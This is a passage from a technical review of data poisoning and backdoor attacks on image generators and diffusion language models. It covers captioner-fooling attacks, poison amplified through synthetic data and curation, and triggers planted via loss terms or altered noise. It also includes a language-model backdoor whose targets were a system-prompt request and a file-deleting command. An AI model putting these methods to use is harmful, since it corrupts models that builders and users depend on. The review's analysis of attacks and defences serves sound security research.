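Combining JPEG compression, training only at high noise levels and masking the background brings poisoned pictures back to the level of clean ones, which undermines the protection these tools offer. The benefit of training only at high noise levels is less consistent than the average suggests. It raised the score from 0.10 to 0.25 for one poison that raises the denoising error, but lowered the score for three of the six poisons. The main tests also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and pictures of objects. An artist's style fills the whole canvas, so masking the background wouldn't help someone trying to copy it. JPEG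 compression with high noise levels needs no mask and does nearly as well on objects, but this doesn't establish that it would do as well on styles.

### Newer models

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 text-to-image models in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They found that every model since DALL-E 3 (2023) whose developers document their captions uses a vision-language model to write them. The vision-language model generates a new caption from the image, replacing any text that came with it. A statue posted online with the caption "cat" is recaptioned as a statue, so plain mismatched pairs no longer survive.

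Nightshade images do survive, because the captioner correctly identifies a dog. But Wu and colleagues expect them to have little effect on models other than the one the attacker optimised them for. Their own attack targets the captioner instead, altering the pixels of a statue picture so that the captioner describes a cat. Across three open captioners and two datasets, 71% to 93% of the altered pictures received the false caption. A version for captioners whose weights are secret succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft.

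The resulting pairs corrupted newer models as well as older ones. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL and FLUX, a 2024 model that uses a transformer instead of the older U-Net. They counted a failure whenever CLIP didn't detect the requested concept in the output. This happens about 9% of the time with a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Model | Failures, fooled captioner | Failures, plain mismatched pairs |
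|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

So the newer architecture gives no protection once false captions are in the data. However, this attack used a large amount of poison. The researchers targeted 25 concepts at once with 125 images each, so a quarter of the 12,500 fine-tuning pairs were poisoned. Their result for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, is more persuasive. The poison for each concept made up 0.1% of the data, and the failure rate was 97%.

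Evidence about clean-label poison on the newest models is thin. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) computes pixel changes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tests them on Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer model. Faces and artworks came out visibly degraded, but the paper calls the results "not yet conclusive". *BlurGuard* (2025) reports that protection computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 transfers to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX better than an earlier method's did. That protection is meant to prevent image editing and involves no training, so this is little evidence about poisoning. Neither paper reports training one of the newest models on Nightshade images.

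Poison that is visible in the picture doesn't depend on the encoder. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) blends a logo into training images and leaves the captions alone. Because no caption mentions the logo, the model doesn't tie it to any particular word and adds it to pictures of all sorts. When every training image carried the logo, it appeared in 45% of SDXL's output and 24% of FLUX's on one dataset, and in 40% and 34% on another. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, since their resolutions differ. Both models fell well short of an ideal learner, which would have put the logo in every picture.

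### The case for Nightshade and the case against

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade to artists as a last defence against companies that ignore opt-out lists and requests not to crawl a site. Companies follow these only voluntarily, and artists have no practical way to check whether they do. Poisoned images give companies a reason to comply, even if the images don't ruin a model. If scraped images might be harmful, a company has to pay to check them, which makes buying a licence comparatively cheaper. Wu and colleagues likewise expect a contest between attackers and defenders to raise the cost of training on scraped images.

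It is unclear whether Nightshade has imposed any such cost. All the training experiments described here used the researchers' own copies of models, and none of the papers documents damage to a model in commercial use. This is only weak evidence that no damage has occurred, because a company that found some would probably go back to an earlier version without disclosing the problem.

One objection is that poison harms anyone who trains on the images, including an open-source project with little money for filtering or a researcher who had permission. Another is that anyone can use the method, so a company could poison the name of a competitor's product as easily as an artist can poison "fantasy art".

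Nightshade may not protect an individual artist much. Corrupting a concept takes dozens of images even in the favourable conditions of a fine-tuning experiment, so one person's portfolio matters only as part of a collective effort. Filters that compare images with captions remove some of the poisoned images, along with some genuine ones. Once an artist has posted a picture, they can't update the pixel changes in other people's copies. A model builder can collect the picture now and train on it years later, with an encoder that didn't exist when the artist made it.

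## When the model outputs more poison than it was fed, and passes it on

Pan and colleagues poisoned images by stamping a visible pattern on them, unlike Nightshade, which makes changes that people are meant to overlook. This let them count how often a trained model reproduced the pattern. They trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR10 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two small sets of photographs, ImageNette (ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet) and Caltech15 (fifteen classes of 200 images each).

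The stamped images came from other classes but carried the target class's caption. In ImageNette the target was the garbage truck, so no genuine garbage truck image had a stamp. One stamp was a small black-and-white square, and the other was a faint Hello Kitty picture.

### How much amplification there is

The researchers generated 1,000 images for the garbage-truck prompt using a model trained on data with 10% poison and the square stamp. Classifiers sorted them into four groups. The middle column gives the make-up of the training images with the same caption.

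| Kind of image | Training images with this caption | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject, stamped | 47% | 54.0% |
| Garbage truck, stamped | 0% | 19.4% |
| Wrong subject, no stamp | 0% | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, no stamp | 53% | 26.1% |

Altogether, 73.4% of the output carried the stamp. That is seven times the 10% contamination share, but the right baseline is ε_c, the poisoned share for that caption. Pan and colleagues mark it in their charts and compute it as

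$$\varepsilon_c = \frac{p\,N_{\text{other}}}{p\,N_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

where p is the share of other-class images that they stamped. ImageNette has 9,469 training images, according to *Learn2Mix* (2024), or about 947 per class. Ten per cent of the other nine classes is about 852 images, and 852/(852 + 947) is 47%. (The main text of the paper defines the 10% as a share of the whole dataset, which would make the baseline 50%.) The real amplification is therefore a factor of about 1.5.

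Most of the excess comes from stamped garbage trucks, which the training set didn't contain. They account for 19 of the 26 extra percentage points, while stamped images of the wrong subject exceed their training share by only 7. So the model reproduced the false pairing roughly as often as it appeared in training, but also spread the stamp to pictures of the right subject. The network probably learned the stamp and the subject as partly separate features of the caption. The GANs and VAEs that Zhao, Ren and colleagues trained on coloured shapes also produced combinations missing from the training data, but kept each feature about as common as it was in that data.

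The same calculation for the other settings that the paper reports in full gives similar or larger factors.

| Dataset | p | Stamped in training, this caption | Stamped in output | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 50.2% | 1.6 |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 73.4% | 1.5 |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90.4% | 2.2 |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94.0% | 1.6 |

Amplification can also happen when the captions are correct. Pan and colleagues stamped images of the target class and left their captions correct. Every generated image showed the right subject, but the stamp was again more common in the output than in the training data.

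The number of stamped trucks is less certain than the total suggests. The classifier that looked for stamps was 99.5% accurate on ImageNette, but its training set had stamps only on images of other classes, so it had never seen a stamped truck. The paper includes examples, so some stamped trucks do exist. It doesn't report variation across training runs, which matters because small fine-tuned models can vary a lot.

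### Guidance and duplicates

The main experiments used a guidance weight of 5. Pan and colleagues also tried 1, 2 and 10. Stronger guidance produced more stamped images, most noticeably at 10% poison. The contamination share had a larger effect than the guidance weight.

A perfect network wouldn't respond to guidance this way, but one that treats the stamp as a separate feature might. In the poisoned dataset, every stamped image has the garbage-truck caption, compared with 11% of the unstamped ones. If guidance acted on the stamp independently of the rest of the image, a strength of 1 would multiply the odds of a stamp by nine. This would explain both the effect of guidance and the stamped trucks, but nobody has tested it.

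Stamping duplicated images made the model copy its training data more closely but hardly changed the amount of poison in its output. Across four settings, the share of stamped images with the wrong subject rose by 0.5 to 4.0 percentage points, and the share of stamped images with the right subject rose by 0.3 to 1.9. All eight changes were increases, so there is probably some effect, but with 1,000 images per model, none exceeds twice its sampling error.

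### The change near 5%

The kind of failure depends on the poisoning rate. On ImageNette, most of the stamped images still showed a garbage truck at a rate of 1%, but most showed something else at 5% and above. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and attribute it to the growing influence of the false labels.

A plausible reason is that Stable Diffusion had already learned what a garbage truck looks like before fine-tuning began. A few false captions are enough to add a simple stamp to its images of trucks, but replacing the truck takes many more. "Phase transition" implies a sharp threshold, but four contamination shares (1%, 2%, 5% and 10%) are too few to establish one. At 5%, stamped images of the wrong subject were twice as common as stamped trucks, so on ImageNette the two were probably equally common somewhere between 2% and 5%.

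The 5% figure is also specific to a dataset with ten classes, where it corresponds to an ε_c of 31%. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, an attacker would reach the same ε_c by poisoning about 0.045% of the images. If the change depends on ε_c, as it should for a model that learns each prompt separately, it would occur in a large dataset at a share of poisoned images that looks negligible.

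### Searching the output for poison

FID gives little warning of poisoning, as the CIFAR10 scores quoted earlier showed. The table adds scores for the other two datasets, again at 10% poison and on prompts other than the target.

| Dataset | Clean model | Square stamp | Hello Kitty stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 5.868 | 5.460 | 6.005 |
| ImageNette | 22.912 | 22.879 | 22.939 |
| Caltech15 | 46.489 | 44.260 | 45.351 |

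Four of the six poisoned models scored better than the clean one.

Generated images are more useful when a detector examines them one by one. Pan and colleagues took three methods for finding poisoned images in a classifier's training set and applied them to the diffusion model's output as well. One of them, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of an image that still produces the classifier's answer. In a stamped image that part is tiny, because the stamp alone is enough. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

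AUROC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons. The largest gain was for Cognitive Distillation on Caltech15 with 1% poison and the Hello Kitty stamp, where AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.803. Many gains were small, and the smallest was 0.001.

Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher share of stamped images, but that explains only part of it at best. AUROC compares one poisoned image with one clean image, so it doesn't depend directly on how many of each there are. Part of the gain could come from how the researchers decided which generated images were poisoned. They knew exactly which training images were poisoned, but they presumably used a classifier to label the generated ones, and it may miss the same faint stamps that the detectors miss.

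The amplification makes manual inspection easier. If 73% of the images generated for one prompt carry an odd square, a person who looks at ten of them will almost certainly see it. That narrows the search for poisoned training images to the roughly 1,800 with that caption, though it doesn't identify which of them are poisoned. This check requires training the model first, which took about a day on four GPUs in these experiments.

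### Classifiers trained on the output

Companies often use generated images as extra training data for classifiers. The stamp can then become a trigger in the usual sense, because a classifier that has learned to associate it with a class may assign any stamped image to that class. The attack success rate is the share of stamped test images that the classifier assigns to that class.

Pan and colleagues found that a poisoned diffusion model could partly clean the data. They trained one classifier on the poisoned training set and another on the same number of generated images. Besides the two stamps, they tested WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. The table gives attack success rates.

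| Dataset and trigger | 1% poison, training set | 1%, generated | 5% poison, training set | 5%, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 64.6% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette, warp | 95.7% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 83.0% | 47.7% | 95.9% | 64.8% |
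| Caltech15, warp | 90.0% | 29.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

The paper's highlighted result, a success rate below 2% at 1% poison, holds for ImageNette but for only one of the three triggers on Caltech15. The cleaning also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, by 3 to 8 percentage points for ImageNette and 9 to 13 for Caltech15.

Pan and colleagues' explanation follows from the change near 5%. At low contamination, most stamped images in the output show the right subject, so their labels are correct. A classifier can learn "garbage truck" from the truck without relying much on the stamp.

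Two later attacks show that correct labels don't make the poison harmless. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) stamped either all or half of the CIFAR10 training images in one class, left the labels unchanged, and trained a diffusion model on the dataset from scratch. They then generated an equal number of images per class and mixed them one to one with clean photographs to train a classifier. Stamped images made up 5% or 2.5% of this mixture, respectively. For comparison, they put the same share of poison directly into real training data.

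| Trigger | All stamped: direct | All stamped: through the generator | Half stamped: direct | Half stamped: through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (stripes) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

Simple patterns survived the generator better than fine-grained ones such as Narcissus and COMBAT. Stamping the pattern on only half the class's images weakened the attack more when the poison went through the generator than when it didn't, because the model reproduced the pattern less consistently. The extra images made the classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary images than one trained on clean real data, so the victim would see only an improvement in accuracy.

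Fine-tuning an existing model was harder. Stable Diffusion's latents lose fine detail, and denoising tends to smooth away what remains. Plain fine-tuning with the COMBAT trigger gave an attack success rate of 2.5%. Lu and colleagues raised this to 46.5% by making the trigger survive blurring and by changing the training objective. An attacker who controls only the data can't change the objective, but the 2.5% may understate what data alone can achieve. The plain version appears to have been trained only on images of the target class, and the trigger leaked into the other classes. Adding a loss term to preserve those classes made the largest difference of any component. The paper doesn't report ordinary fine-tuning on the whole poisoned dataset, which would be the fairest test.

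TEMPO-Diffusion also requires control of training. In their tests, Aiken and colleagues made the corrupt model insert a magenta square into some images of one class, with no special starting noise. They then trained classifiers entirely on its output, for CIFAR10, the German traffic-sign set GTSRB, and CALISA, a new set of 40 Canadian and US sign classes. In the "same class" attack, the affected images are labeled correctly. In the "one-to-one" attack, a request for one class sometimes returns an image of another class with the square on it. The two figures in each table cell are for a standard sampler and a faster one.

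| Dataset and attack | Affected share of that class's images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, same class | 8.8% / 10.2% | 96.5% / 49.2% |
| GTSRB, same class | 11.5% / 10.9% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
| CALISA, same class | 11.7% / 13.3% | 64.4% / 28.6% |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% / 3.9% | 100% / 53.8% |

A rate of 2.7% in one CALISA class means about 27 bad images among 40,000, which was enough for the attack to succeed completely. The faster sampler produced more bad images but a much weaker attack, so their number alone doesn't predict the damage. The one-to-one attack was supposed to affect only one class of sign, but the square misled the classifier on other classes too.

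These results are easier to reconcile once the set-ups are side by side.

| | Pan and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Aiken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Training images and captions | Training data, and the objective when fine-tuning | Training data and objective |
| Labels of affected images in the output | Mostly right at 1%, mostly wrong from 5% | Right | Right or wrong, depending on the attack |
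| Clean photographs added | None | As many as generated images | None |
| Classifier | Already trained on ImageNet | Trained from scratch | Not specified |

The classifier may be the most important difference. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet, so the classifier that Pan and colleagues used could probably recognise garbage trucks before it saw any generated images. A classifier trained from scratch has to learn the class and the stamp together, so it is more likely to rely on the stamp. The patterns also differ. Lu and colleagues used patterns designed to work with correct labels, and the magenta square covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR10 image. Repeating the ImageNette experiment with an untrained classifier would show how much of the cleaning effect depends on earlier training. Until then, passing a suspect dataset through a diffusion model is not a dependable way to clean it.

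### Poison that nobody asks for

All three image experiments generated every class in equal numbers, which guarantees that the poisoned class appears in the next training set. This isn't realistic for a model that accepts any prompt. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned a language model and had it answer queries from ordinary training collections. Less than 0.1% of the answers contained the poison, although the model readily gave poisoned answers when a query touched on the targeted topic.

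The reason was that hardly any queries concerned the poisoned topic, at most 0.24% in four tests on collections of 160,000 to 3.2 million queries. Adding more poison, even up to 40% of the training data, doesn't help the attacker, because the attacker doesn't control the queries.

Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the poison inside answers to unrelated questions. They looked for common phrases that many different continuations could follow, and inserted the poison after them. The next model then became about as badly infected as the poisoned original. Jang and colleagues' Silent Branding attack on image models is similar because its logo isn't tied to any word in the caption. Such poison should spread through synthetic data more easily than a corrupted "garbage truck", but Jang and colleagues didn't train a second model to check.

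### Training on the model's own output

Repeated training on generated data can corrupt a model without any attacker. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) reviews research on this effect and reports that, in many types of model, such retraining gradually removes the tails of the real distribution. The extreme outcome is called model collapse.

Even an ideal learner would lose rare images this way, because each generation trains on a finite sample. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a rare condition, and each new model trains on 25,000 images generated by the previous one. A given sample then has about an 8% chance of containing no images of the condition. Once that happens, no later model can recover the condition from synthetic data alone.

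Poison could grow in the same loop. In the ImageNette experiment, training raised the odds of a stamp for the garbage-truck prompt about threefold, from 47:53 to 73:27. If the odds rose by the same factor in each generation, the stamped share would reach 89% in the second and 96% in the third. Pan and colleagues trained only one generation, so the factor could well change, particularly since the second would start with stamped trucks already in its data.

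Keeping some real data in every generation's training set limits the drift. If half of each training set is real and the model copies its data exactly, any deviation from the real distribution halves with each generation. This works only if the real half is clean, because an attacker who can poison it adds new poison to every generation.

### Curation, honest and hostile

Generated images are usually selected before they go back into training. For example, a service may show users several versions and keep the ones they choose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) showed that a model retrained only on such choices converges to whatever users like most. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) added hostile users, whom a competitor might hire to spoil the model.

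Let r(x) be how much honest users like image x and r̃(x) how much hostile users pretend to like it. If a share φ of the users are hostile and each user chooses from a large number of images, the next model's distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

It follows that the average of e^r, a measure of how well the output suits honest users, changes in each round by

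$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The variance term is never negative, so honest users always push the average up. Hostile users push it down only if their choices correlate negatively with honest preferences. They reverse the trend only if their term is larger than the variance term.

For example, suppose a model produces 10% portraits and 90% landscapes, and honest users are twice as likely to choose a given portrait as a given landscape. With no hostile users, the odds of a portrait double in each round, and after ten rounds 99% of the output is portraits. If hostile users prefer landscapes by the same factor, portraits still take over completely as long as the hostile share of users, φ, is below one third. When φ is between one third and two thirds, the model settles on a mixture in which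 the share of portraits is 2 − 3φ. When φ is above two thirds, portraits disappear.

An attacker who chooses carefully what to alter can do better than this. Wei and Zhang retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR10 under a made-up ranking in which users liked aeroplanes most and trucks least. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and 25,000 of them went into the next training set. The attacker reversed 20% of the recorded comparisons between pairs of images, choosing those that would do the most damage. After several rounds, the output consisted mainly of the three lowest-ranked classes. Reversing a random 20% gave results that differed widely between runs. The 20% is a share of comparisons, not users, so it can't be compared directly with φ.

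A single round of the attack had a milder effect. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average reward was 6.36 with honest curation and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. A model that produced all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so one round roughly cancelled the users' influence, and reversing it took several rounds. The images stayed about as sharp as before, so nobody would notice the attack by looking at them one at a time.

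Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. In their experiment, it pulled the output back towards the real mix of classes but not towards what users preferred. If the builder's goal is to match the real distribution, though, adding real data worked. Their theorem on this point also gives only a lower bound on the average of e^r. With hostile curation, the bound can fall below the starting value, but that doesn't prove the average does.

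Real data makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in preferences. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that, when the reward changes by a bounded amount, retraining is stable with regularisation but unstable without it. The portrait example shows why this might happen. With curated data alone, the model ends up producing only the favourite kind of image, so a small change in preferences can change its entire output if it changes which kind is the favourite. If half of each training set is real and all users are honest, the share of portraits settles at 25% instead of 100%, whatever share the model starts with.

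Users' tastes can also change as they see more of the output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. If all the training data are synthetic and chosen by users, the system ends up producing a single item, and an early advantage can decide which one, so an attacker would need to act only near the beginning. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point, and the researchers propose an algorithm that chooses the reference data to steer it towards a desired result. An attacker who could tamper with the reference data would have the same control.

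## Hidden behaviour behind a trigger, and how to find it

The attacks described so far change what ordinary users receive, so anyone who looks at enough of the right output can notice them. A backdoor gives the model a second distribution, q, which it produces only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. If η is the chance that an ordinary input happens to contain the trigger, and the model is otherwise perfect, users see

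$$(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\, q$$

This is the contamination formula with η in place of the contamination share ε. An attacker can poison 10% of the training set and still keep η far below one in a billion. Ordinary samples then look clean under any test.

### From rain removal to random noise

*Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Tian and colleagues, 2019) describes the first attack of this kind on generative models. The attack targets models that turn one image into another, such as a network that removes raindrops from a car's camera pictures. Such a network trains on pairs of rainy and clear pictures. The attacker pastes a red traffic light into the rainy picture and a green one at the same place in the clear picture, so the model learns to turn the red light green while it removes the rain.

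To add a trigger, the attacker makes two equal-sized sets of altered pairs. In one set, a cartoon pattern appears with the red light and the light turns green, while in the other the pattern is missing and the light stays red. The model therefore learns to turn the light green only when the pattern is present. The attacker needs access only to the training data, and in principle someone could trigger the attack by putting the pattern beside a real traffic light.

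A GAN that generates faces from random numbers is harder to attack this way. The training program draws the random numbers itself, so an attacker who only adds images to the training set can't tie them to a particular input. A GAN that learned the poisoned data perfectly would show the attacker's target image to every user at the same rate. When Rawat and colleagues tried this attack, they had to poison at least 10% of the training set to get reasonable copies of the target, and at that level the attack was easy to notice and made training unstable.

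Attackers therefore changed the training procedure. BAAAN, a 2020 attack on GANs and autoencoders, trains the generator against two discriminators in turn. One compares ordinary output with real data, and the other compares output on trigger inputs with the attacker's target. Rawat and colleagues found a simpler method that also works on VAEs, which is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z^*}\left\|G(z^*) - \rho(z^*)\right\|^2$$

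Here z* is a trigger input and ρ(z*) is the output the attacker wants for it. The stealth term can be either the usual training loss or the squared difference between the new generator's ordinary output and a clean generator's. With the second option, the attacker needs a finished model but no training data.

Another version adds units to some layers and trains only the new units. Rawat and colleagues used it to make the face generator StyleGAN produce a stop sign for one chosen input. The attack took less than a day on one GPU, a small fraction of the original training time, and changed the pixels of ordinary faces by just over 2% on average.

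### Tying noise to a target image

An attacker who controls a diffusion model's training program can change the noise that it adds. Let y be the target image, r an image of the trigger and n random noise. A poisoned training example at noise level t is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;y + b_t\,r + c_t\,n$$

Ordinary training has b_t = 0 and c_t = √(1−ᾱ_t). BadDiffusion, the attack introduced in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022), keeps c_t the same but sets b_t = 1 − √ᾱ_t. At low noise levels, x_t is close to the target, and at the highest level it is noise centred on the trigger instead of on zero. The network learns to turn this noise into the target. In the paper's example, adding a pair of glasses to the starting noise always produces the same picture of a cat.

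*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) mixes the trigger and the noise in proportions 1−γ and γ, so b_t = (1−γ)√(1−ᾱ_t) and c_t = γ√(1−ᾱ_t). VillanDiffusion extends the idea to other noise schedules, faster samplers and models that take prompts. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats all three attacks as one process with different coefficients.

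The attacks differ in what the network must output for a poisoned example. In BadDiffusion, it must output n plus a multiple of r, which is about half of r at the highest noise level. The ordinary sampler then removes the trigger along with the noise, so the attacker only has to supply the starting noise. In TrojDiff, the network outputs n alone, and a special sampler subtracts the trigger at each step. The attacker must therefore control the victim's sampling code as well as the starting noise, which is a demanding requirement.

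All three attacks work well under their own assumptions. Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the training data was enough to plant the backdoor, and that a few rounds of fine-tuning could add it to a clean model. Chen and colleagues targeted whole classes as well as single images. On celebrity faces, their attack produced the chosen class up to 96.9% of the time, and it produced targets from outside the dataset more than 98% of the time.

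But BadDiffusion depends on the sampler. Chou and colleagues derived the extra multiple of r for the original, slow sampler, and most people now use faster ones. *VillanDiffusion* (2023) compares the two attacks with a stop sign as the trigger, a hat as the target and a 20% poison rate. With the fast sampler DDIM, BadDiffusion's output had a mean squared error of 0.236 from the hat, so the attack failed, while VillanDiffusion's error was 0.00004. A user who switched to DDIM would have disabled the BadDiffusion backdoor without knowing it was there.

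### Control of training, or only of data

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rain removal (2019) | Input photograph | Training pairs |
| BAAAN | Starting noise | Training procedure |
| Extra penalty on a GAN or VAE | Starting noise | Training procedure, or a finished model |
| BadDiffusion | Starting noise or input image | Data and training objective |
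| TrojDiff | Starting noise | Data, training objective and sampler |
| VillanDiffusion | Starting noise or prompt | Data and training objective |

Every attack that puts its trigger in the starting noise requires control of training or of a finished model. Poisoning the data alone can be enough when the trigger is in something the training set contains, such as an input picture or a caption.

This mostly limits noise triggers to insiders and model publishers. Even they face Aiken and colleagues' objection that the victim's machine generates the noise. BadDiffusion avoids this objection when the model repairs or edits pictures, because the user supplies the starting image.

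Prompt triggers are much easier to deliver, since people copy and paste prompts. Chou and colleagues mention an attack that corrupts only the text encoder, so inspecting the denoiser would find nothing. But users can type a trigger made of ordinary words by accident. In one test of EvilEdit, the weight-editing attack, the trigger was "beautiful dog" and the output was a zebra. For that trigger, η is far from negligible, and a tester who tried enough prompts about dogs would find the trigger.

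### The comparison in diffusion language models

Research on diffusion language models provides a rare direct comparison between poisoning the data and changing the training procedure. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in words hidden behind a mask symbol. It generates text by starting from a row of masks and filling them in. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 139 million weights on two text collections, using two combinations of trigger and target.

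In the data-only attack, the researchers inserted a trigger word such as "scooted" into the first half of a text and put the target sentence at the start of the second half. Their own attack, ShadowMask, also changes the noising process. In poisoned texts, it replaces the hidden words with the trigger word instead of the mask symbol, so the network learns directly to turn the trigger into the target. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four combinations of trigger and text collection.

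| Contamination share | From scratch, data only | From scratch, ShadowMask | Fine-tuned, data only | Fine-tuned, ShadowMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0–9% | 79–100% | 0–1% | 34–90% |
| 0.5% | 63–93% | 100% | 0–37% | 88–98% |
| 1% | 72–93% | 93–100% | 2–84% | 90–100% |
| 2.5% | 86–98% | 100% | 41–91% | 91–98% |

Cao and colleagues call plain data poisoning ineffective against these models, which is fair at 0.1% poison but not for models trained from scratch on 0.5% or more. ShadowMask's advantage over plain poisoning is that it needs several times less poison.

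The fine-tuning results are more favourable to their view, but they depend heavily on the target. At 1% poison, the data-only attack succeeded 2–4% of the time when the target was a sentence asking for the system prompt, and 78–84% of the time when it was a short command that deletes files, though the trigger word also differed. Fine-tuning updated only two of the network's twelve blocks, plus its input and output layers, so it was a hard test.

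Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, planted backdoors by poisoning only the data. They fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, using the standard training procedure and a black square in the picture as the trigger. The attacks succeeded 90% to 98.5% of the time, but poison made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, or 40% in one case where lower rates weren't reliable. Together, the two papers suggest that when the trigger can appear in the data, control of training makes a backdoor easier to plant but isn't necessary.

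### Why sampling can't rule out a backdoor

Suppose a trigger is a 10-by-10 patch that raises the starting noise by one standard deviation in all three colour channels. It changes 300 numbers, so the mean of triggered noise is √300, or about 17, standard deviations from the mean of ordinary noise in the direction of the trigger. About two in a billion billion draws of ordinary noise fall at least half that far in that direction.

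A tester who generates a million images and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million ordinary images are bad. But this estimate doesn't apply when an attacker supplies the input.

Rawat and colleagues prove that the chance of catching a backdoor by sampling is usually above zero, though it can be too small to be useful. A neural network is continuous, so if the target looks clearly different from real data, inputs close to the trigger must produce outputs in between the two. In their example, a generator takes 128 random numbers as input and misbehaves whenever all of them are positive. These inputs fill a whole region of the input space, but a random sample lands there with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

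Their experiments with handwritten digits show the same thing. The target was a cartoon devil's face. They measured the squared distance between the output and the target, both in a million random samples and in a gradient descent search for the input whose output was closest to the target.

| Generator | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,820 | 821 |
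| BAAAN | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| Trained from scratch with the penalty | 882 | 0.10 |
| Clean model, retrained | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| Clean model, with added units | 1,814 | 816 |

Random sampling found nothing resembling the devil in any of the generators. The search found it in three of the four corrupted generators, but Rawat and colleagues had supplied the devil's face as the target. A real defender would have to guess the target, perhaps from a collection of illegal or offensive images, or look for unusual outputs.

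The search failed on the model with added units, probably because the gradients there gave no useful direction. Concentrating the search on the added units worked better, but a defender would have to know which units those were. The same attack on a small VAE was easy to find.

### Inspecting weights and activations

A defender who has the model's weights can look for signs of tampering without knowing the target. The crudest backdoor puts two generators in one file, with a rule that picks the second when the trigger appears. Sampling won't expose it, but anyone who reads the network's structure will see the branch. A defender who can only query a remote service can't make this check.

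Added units leave subtler traces. In the small GANs that Rawat and colleagues attacked, the new units had no connections to the old ones across several layers, which left blocks of zeros in the weight matrices. On StyleGAN, the attack replaced one layer with a larger one whose weights looked normal. This added 4.7 million weights, an increase of about 18%, which the researchers doubted would raise suspicion on its own. Of their methods, only searching for the target seemed able to detect this attack.

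For activations, they recommend looking for neurons that stay silent on ordinary inputs, and for outputs that change a lot after tiny changes to the weights or the input. These suggestions are sensible, but the main experiments measure which attacks each type of inspection can expose, not how often it would raise a false alarm on a clean model. Chou and colleagues tried Adversarial Neuron Pruning, an existing backdoor defence, on diffusion models and found that whether it revealed the right target depended heavily on its settings. They thought it more promising to clip values during sampling, which blocks the backdoor without detecting it.

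### Recovering the trigger from the shift it causes

BadDiffusion's objective leaves a trace that a defender can search for. At the highest noise level, a clean network returns nearly all of its input as its noise estimate, so adding a pattern r to the input should shift the average estimate by about r. A network with a BadDiffusion backdoor has learned to shift its average estimate by only half of r when r is the trigger.

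The test statistic is therefore the shift in the average noise estimate relative to the pattern that caused it. A defender can use gradient descent to search for a sizeable pattern that gives the smaller shift, then start the sampler from noise containing that pattern and inspect the output. This requires the weights, but not the target or any clean images. For TrojDiff, the network returns only n, so the average estimate hardly moves and the defender has to search for a different ratio.

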